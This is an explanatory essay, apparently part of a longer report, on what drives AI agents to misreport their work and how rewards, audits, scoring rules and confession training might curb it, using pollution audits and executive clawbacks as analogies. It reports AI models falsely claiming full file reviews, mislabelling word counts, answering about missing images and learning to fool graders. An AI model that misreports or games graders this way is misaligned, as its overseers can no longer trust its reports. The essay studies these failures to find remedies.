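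Models may also have learned the habit from training tasks where their claims were true. If every training task was short enough for the model to finish, "I have checked all the files" would always be true, and training would reinforce the sentence even though no grader was fooled. On a longer task, the model might stop early and still write it. This explanation differs from Greenblatt's suspicion and OpenAI's diagnosis of o3, in which graders rewarded false claims during training.

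Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training caused the overclaims they counted, and none of these studies trained copies of one model under different rewards. The remedy still depends on the cause. If agents overlook their failures, clearer error messages and instructions should remove most false reports. If graders reward false claims, developers need graders that compare the claims with the log. If agents overclaim because their training tasks were too easy, better grading will help only when the training includes work that models often leave unfinished.

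## What happens when reports are checked or rewards are separated from them

If a reward causes misreporting, separating the reward from the report should reduce it. Checking reports should also reduce it, because false ones are more likely to be caught. But a fall in misreporting after checks is weaker evidence that the reward was the cause. A careless clerk may take more care once she knows her employer will check her entries, even if her pay never depended on them.

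### Auditors chosen by the factories they inspect

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and reports the readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board can fine or close a factory with high readings, so a firm that reports high readings may lose a client. The firm's income may therefore depend on readings it reports itself.

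Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the board at 473 factories. Gavi introduced its later checks as general requirements, but here a lottery placed about half of the factories under new rules, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
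- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Factories under the old rules paid about 24,000 on average, less than the estimated cost of taking the measurements.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the most accurate half of the auditors, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

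Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at some factories still under the old rules, without passing the results to the board or using them to set anyone's pay. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. For particles in boiler smoke, they counted readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| Readings just below the limit | Old rules | New rules |
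|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Independent readings | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, 56% of the independent readings across all eight pollutants met the legal limit, but auditors reported about 84% as meeting it. The new rules cut this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

The low price of audits suggests that some auditors never took the readings and made up the numbers instead. An AI agent does something similar when it claims to have read a file it never opened.

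In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it worked under the new rules. The difference across all reports in the two groups was 15 points, so more honest firms signing up for the new rules does not explain the change.

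A stricter comparison also subtracts the independent reading, in case the factories had become cleaner. By this measure, the new rules raised reported pollution by 0.21 standard deviations overall and by 0.15 within the same firm. The within-firm estimate is no longer statistically significant, because far fewer readings had an independent match.

### Cleaner factories, and what the trial cannot separate

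About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than other factories, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from water pollution at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings that met the limit hardly changed, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

Part of that estimated reduction comes from a few very dirty factories under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings are real because the same factories had poor records and high levels of other pollutants.

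The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. However, pay for accuracy began only in the second year, when reported pollution at factories under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories and to the earlier trend. This suggests that the pay had an effect, assuming nothing else changed between the two years for only one group. There is also tentative evidence that the checks helped. Auditors reported more accurately at factories under the old rules if they had recently had a reading unexpectedly repeated at one.

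The four changes may also depend on one another. Repeat readings give an auditor little reason to be accurate if factories can still choose the most lenient auditor. A flat fee would not stop a factory from bribing the auditor. The trial shows that auditors' incentives caused much of their misreporting, but it does not show that removing the factory's power to hire and fire them would have been enough without the checks.

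Gujarat's regulator changed its audit system in 2015 and now requires random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. (J-PAL is a research network that runs randomised trials of public policies.)

### Taking back executives' pay

American regulators have tried to remove executives' gain from misreporting by making companies take back excess pay, which is known as a *clawback*. Under SEC Rule 10D-1, adopted in October 2022, companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq have needed a clawback policy since December 2023. When such a company has to restate its accounts, it must recalculate the performance pay that executives received over the previous three financial years and recover any excess, even if the executive did nothing wrong.

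Suppose a chief executive earns a bonus of 1% of profit. The company reports a profit of $100 million and pays her $1 million, but later corrects the profit to $80 million. She must return $200,000.

The rule adds no fine, so if she is caught, she is no worse off than if the accounts had been right from the start. Here, the penalty in the earlier condition for misreporting equals the gain. With a 10% chance of detection, the $200,000 is still worth $180,000 to her on average. Recovery can therefore deter her only alongside something else, such as conscience or the risk of dismissal or prosecution.

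The rule also doesn't cover some of the pay that researchers have linked to misreporting. It applies to rewards that depend on accounting results or the share price, such as a bonus for reaching a profit target, but not to options that an executive receives just for staying in the job. Burns and Kedia, however, linked misreporting to options and not to bonuses.

Many companies adopted clawbacks voluntarily before the rule. *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2012) found that restatements became less common at these companies afterwards. But a board that chooses to adopt clawbacks may also be tightening its accounting in other ways.

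The fall in restatements is also hard to interpret because a restatement triggers the loss of pay. A finance director who discovers an old error therefore has a personal reason to call it too small to correct. Companies could be making fewer errors or just admitting fewer of them. In an experiment with financial executives, Pyzoha (2015, *Why Do Restatements Decrease in a Clawback Environment?*) found that those with more performance pay at stake were less willing to accept a restatement that their auditor proposed. Rule 10D-1 limits one way of avoiding the loss of pay by also covering some smaller corrections, which companies make without reissuing their old accounts, but someone still has to decide that an error is large enough to count.

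Executives can also raise profits without misreporting them. In a second study of companies that voluntarily adopted clawbacks, *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (2015), Chan and colleagues found that these companies relied less on accounting estimates to manage their profits and more on business decisions, such as cutting research spending. Clawbacks don't cover such decisions, and the finance executives in Graham and colleagues' study also preferred these decisions to accounting changes.

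The mandatory rule removes the problem of companies choosing whether to adopt, but it applied to almost every listed company at once, which leaves few similar companies for comparison.

### A score that makes honesty the best report

A reward can also depend on the accuracy of a report. Suppose a model answers a question and states the probability that its answer is right. A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring such statements under which the best expected score comes from stating one's true belief. The commonest version charges a penalty equal to the squared error,

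penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

If the model has a 60% chance of being right and states 0.6, its penalty is 0.16 when it is right and 0.36 when it is wrong. The average is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If it states 1, it pays nothing when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.40. In general, with a true chance *p* and a stated probability *r*, the average penalty is

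*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The model's statement affects only the second term, which is zero when *r* equals *p*.

Squaring the error removes an incentive to exaggerate. If the penalty were the size of the error, someone who believed the probability was 0.6 would face an average penalty of 0.48 for stating 0.6 and only 0.40 for stating 1. The accuracy formula in Gujarat had a different weakness. It averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the repeat readings, so a reading that was too low for one pollutant could offset one that was too high for another.

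Small misstatements also add little to the squared penalty. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, stating a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.6 raises its average penalty by only 0.01. If a grader also rewards confidence, even slightly, the best report is above the true probability. With an extra reward of 0.2 × *r*, where *r* is the stated probability, the best report for this model is 0.7.

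A penalty for inaccurate statements of confidence does not by itself encourage good work. A model can avoid the penalty entirely by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a 0 chance of being right. One remedy is to reward a right answer with 1 and subtract the squared error of the stated chance. A model that states its true chance *p* of being right then earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, which rises as its answers improve.

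The scoring rule works only if someone finds out whether the answer was right, but not every answer has to be checked. If a developer checks a random fifth of them, the average penalty falls to a fifth, but a truthful report is still the best one. Biased checking does more harm than partial checking. If the grader accepts 90% of answers and only 60% are right, the rule rewards the model for stating a confidence of 0.9. Africa and Ting's ignored-grade condition had no scoring rule of this kind.

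### Calibrating an agent's ratings of its own actions

*Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes MISE, a method that adds a reward for accurate self-evaluation to the training of AI agents. In one task, an agent types commands to move through a simulated house and tries to cook a meal. The game awards points for only a few actions, such as chopping a tomato, so most useful steps earn nothing.

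To fill the gaps, the agent looks back over each finished attempt and rates every action as useful (1) or not (−1). The ratings serve as an additional reward for the actions. A separate *calibration reward* compares the share of actions the agent rated useful with the share of the available points it earned:

calibration reward = 2 × clip(1.2 − 2 × gap, 0, 1) − 1,

where "clip" replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. If an agent rates 80% of its actions useful and earns 30% of the points, the gap is 0.5 and the calibration reward is −0.6. A gap of up to 0.1 earns the full reward of 1, and a gap of 0.6 or more earns −1.

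The following results are for the model LLaMA3-8B. The success rates come from cooking tasks it had not seen in training. The accuracy figures for its ratings come from 44 attempts, in which the researchers labelled all 764 actions by hand.

| Training | Success rate | Accuracy of self-ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 67.3% |
| Game points only | 24.5% | 68.1% |
| Game points and self-ratings | 25.6% | 65.9% |
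| Game points, self-ratings and calibration | 28.9% | 72.3% |

Self-ratings without calibration added about 1 percentage point to the success rate, and calibration added another 3. Averaged over this and two other sets of tasks, the success rates in the last three rows were 22.3%, 27.4% and 30.5%. Calibration also helped two other models, adding 3.3 points for Qwen2-7B and 1.8 for Gemma2-9B.

Without calibration, the agent rated up to 60% of its actions as useful during training, noticeably more than the calibrated agent did, but completed fewer tasks. It learned to take more of the actions that its ratings overvalued. For example, the original model rated checking what it was carrying as useful in 81% of cases, although this rarely helped with the meal. These checks rose from 8.5% of its actions before training to 24.3% after training on uncalibrated ratings, but only to 14.3% with calibration.

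This is an incentive effect, since the runs began with the same model and differed in their rewards. But it concerns the accuracy of ratings more than honesty. An agent may overrate a useless action because it misunderstands the game, so the rating is not necessarily a misreport.

The calibration reward is also not a proper scoring rule. Yao and colleagues use the size of the gap, not its square, and describe the formula as heuristic. The reward compares the share of steps an agent rates useful with the share of points it earns, and these can differ even when the ratings are accurate. For example, an agent could take 15 useful steps out of 20, fail at a late stage and earn only 30% of the points. If it accurately rated 75% of its steps useful, its calibration reward would be −0.4. The method partly allows for this by tolerating small gaps. Like any scoring rule, it also needs a trusted result,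 which a game supplies automatically but many real tasks do not.

### A confession that cannot lower the first reward

Another approach leaves the reward for the answer unchanged and asks for a second report, which is rewarded separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a user and is then told to write a "confession". In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

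During training, a separate grading model scores only the honesty of the confession. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a test loses no reward by admitting it.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a number after each sentence as though it had counted the words. The third sentence was labeled 12 but had 20 words. In its confession, the model acknowledged that it had not met the requirement.

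On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model both broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure does not show how often the model confessed after breaking an instruction. That rate would be 90% if it broke instructions in 44% of cases, but only 50% if it broke them in 8.8%. The average can also hide large differences between tests.

Part of the evidence for the method comes from a second experiment, in which OpenAI trained a model using an easily fooled grader to reward both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to trick the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth and pointing to the evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will convince a grader. In Bottman and Oblomkov's terms, the honest report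 is more likely to earn the reward.

That experiment lacked a control run in which the model learned to fool the grader without being rewarded for confessing. Its confessions might have improved even without that reward, because a model that has learned a trick may be better at recognising it. Members of the OpenAI team expected accuracy to stay flat or fall without confession training, but they had not tested this.

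### Whether confession training made the model more honest

OpenAI compared the main model with a control model that had the same training except for the confessions. The control already confessed fairly well when asked, and confession training improved this only modestly. The researchers found no deliberate omissions among the failures, either in the trained model or in the model before confession training. The failures came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed.

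If the model was not concealing anything before the training, the training cannot have made it stop, but it may have made the confessions more thorough. More thorough confessions would still help developers find faults, but they would not show that separating the rewards removed a motive to misreport. A longer confession is also more likely to mention the tested fault by luck, and on some tests the trained model confessed slightly more often to faults it had not committed. However, the tests used a different grading question from the training and looked for one specific fault, so the model had not simply learned the training grader's preferences.

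A better test would start with a model that lies when asked about its behaviour. A team at Anthropic did this with several models, some of which it had trained to lie about particular facts. Training the models to answer honestly about unrelated matters raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five test settings. The team also reserved a marked part of the output for honest statements and never rewarded false ones there. This did no better than general honesty training, and the models repeated the same lies in the reserved part.

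The reserved part resembles a confession, so this result is evidence against the idea that a separate reward is enough. A habit learned in one kind of output can spread to another, as it did between correct and buggy programs in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments. But the Anthropic team trained its models differently and may not have trained them enough to separate the two kinds of output.

OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it. The user who asked for the letter still received false word counts. A confession would help that user only if somebody requested it and acted on it.

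### Rewarding an admission that the task is impossible

OpenAI also tried to change the answer the user sees from GPT-5. It gave the model tasks it could not complete, for instance because a tool was broken, and rewarded it for admitting this. Inventing a result, which might have fooled a less careful grader, no longer earned the highest reward.

The *GPT-5 System Card* reports much less deception from GPT-5 than from o3. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In a sample of real conversations, OpenAI's monitor flagged deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. These figures are consistent with the view that o3's false claims came partly from its rewards. But GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewarding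 admissions. The rate also fell more on the missing-image test, which resembled GPT-5's training more closely than the real conversations did.

Later models still misreported in a different situation, the file reviews of OverclaimBench. Smyth and colleagues report that the three GPT-5.6 models gave a misleading account in 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete. The nine other models did so in 75% of theirs.

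| Incomplete reviews | GPT-5.6 models | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a full review | 48% | 55% |
| Did not mention the gap | 45% | 21% |
| Admitted the gap | 6% | 25% |

The GPT-5.6 models made slightly fewer explicit false claims than the others, but they stood out for how often they said nothing about the unread files. Training may have taught them to avoid false statements without teaching them to volunteer their shortcomings, but the difference could equally come from how OpenAI's models tend to write reports. The comparison cannot show that the training failed, because it included no GPT-5.6 model without that training, and misreporting might have been even more common in such a model.

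In the reviews, an agent that stopped after half of the files would have to admit that it could have done more, whereas a model with a broken tool can say that nobody could have finished the task. If a grader rewards admitting to a broken tool but scores an openly partial review below one that looks complete, training still favours hiding unfinished work.

Giving the grader the agent's log would expose the unread files, but whether this discourages false claims depends on how the grader assigns the reward. Smyth and colleagues note that training often gives a whole attempt a single score, even when the grader can see every step. If an agent finds most of the defects and falsely claims to have read every file, a high score makes both the good work and the false claim more likely next time. To discourage the claim, the grader would have to compare it with the log and score it separately. That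 would resemble the repeat readings in Gujarat, except that a program could check every report instead of a fifth of them.
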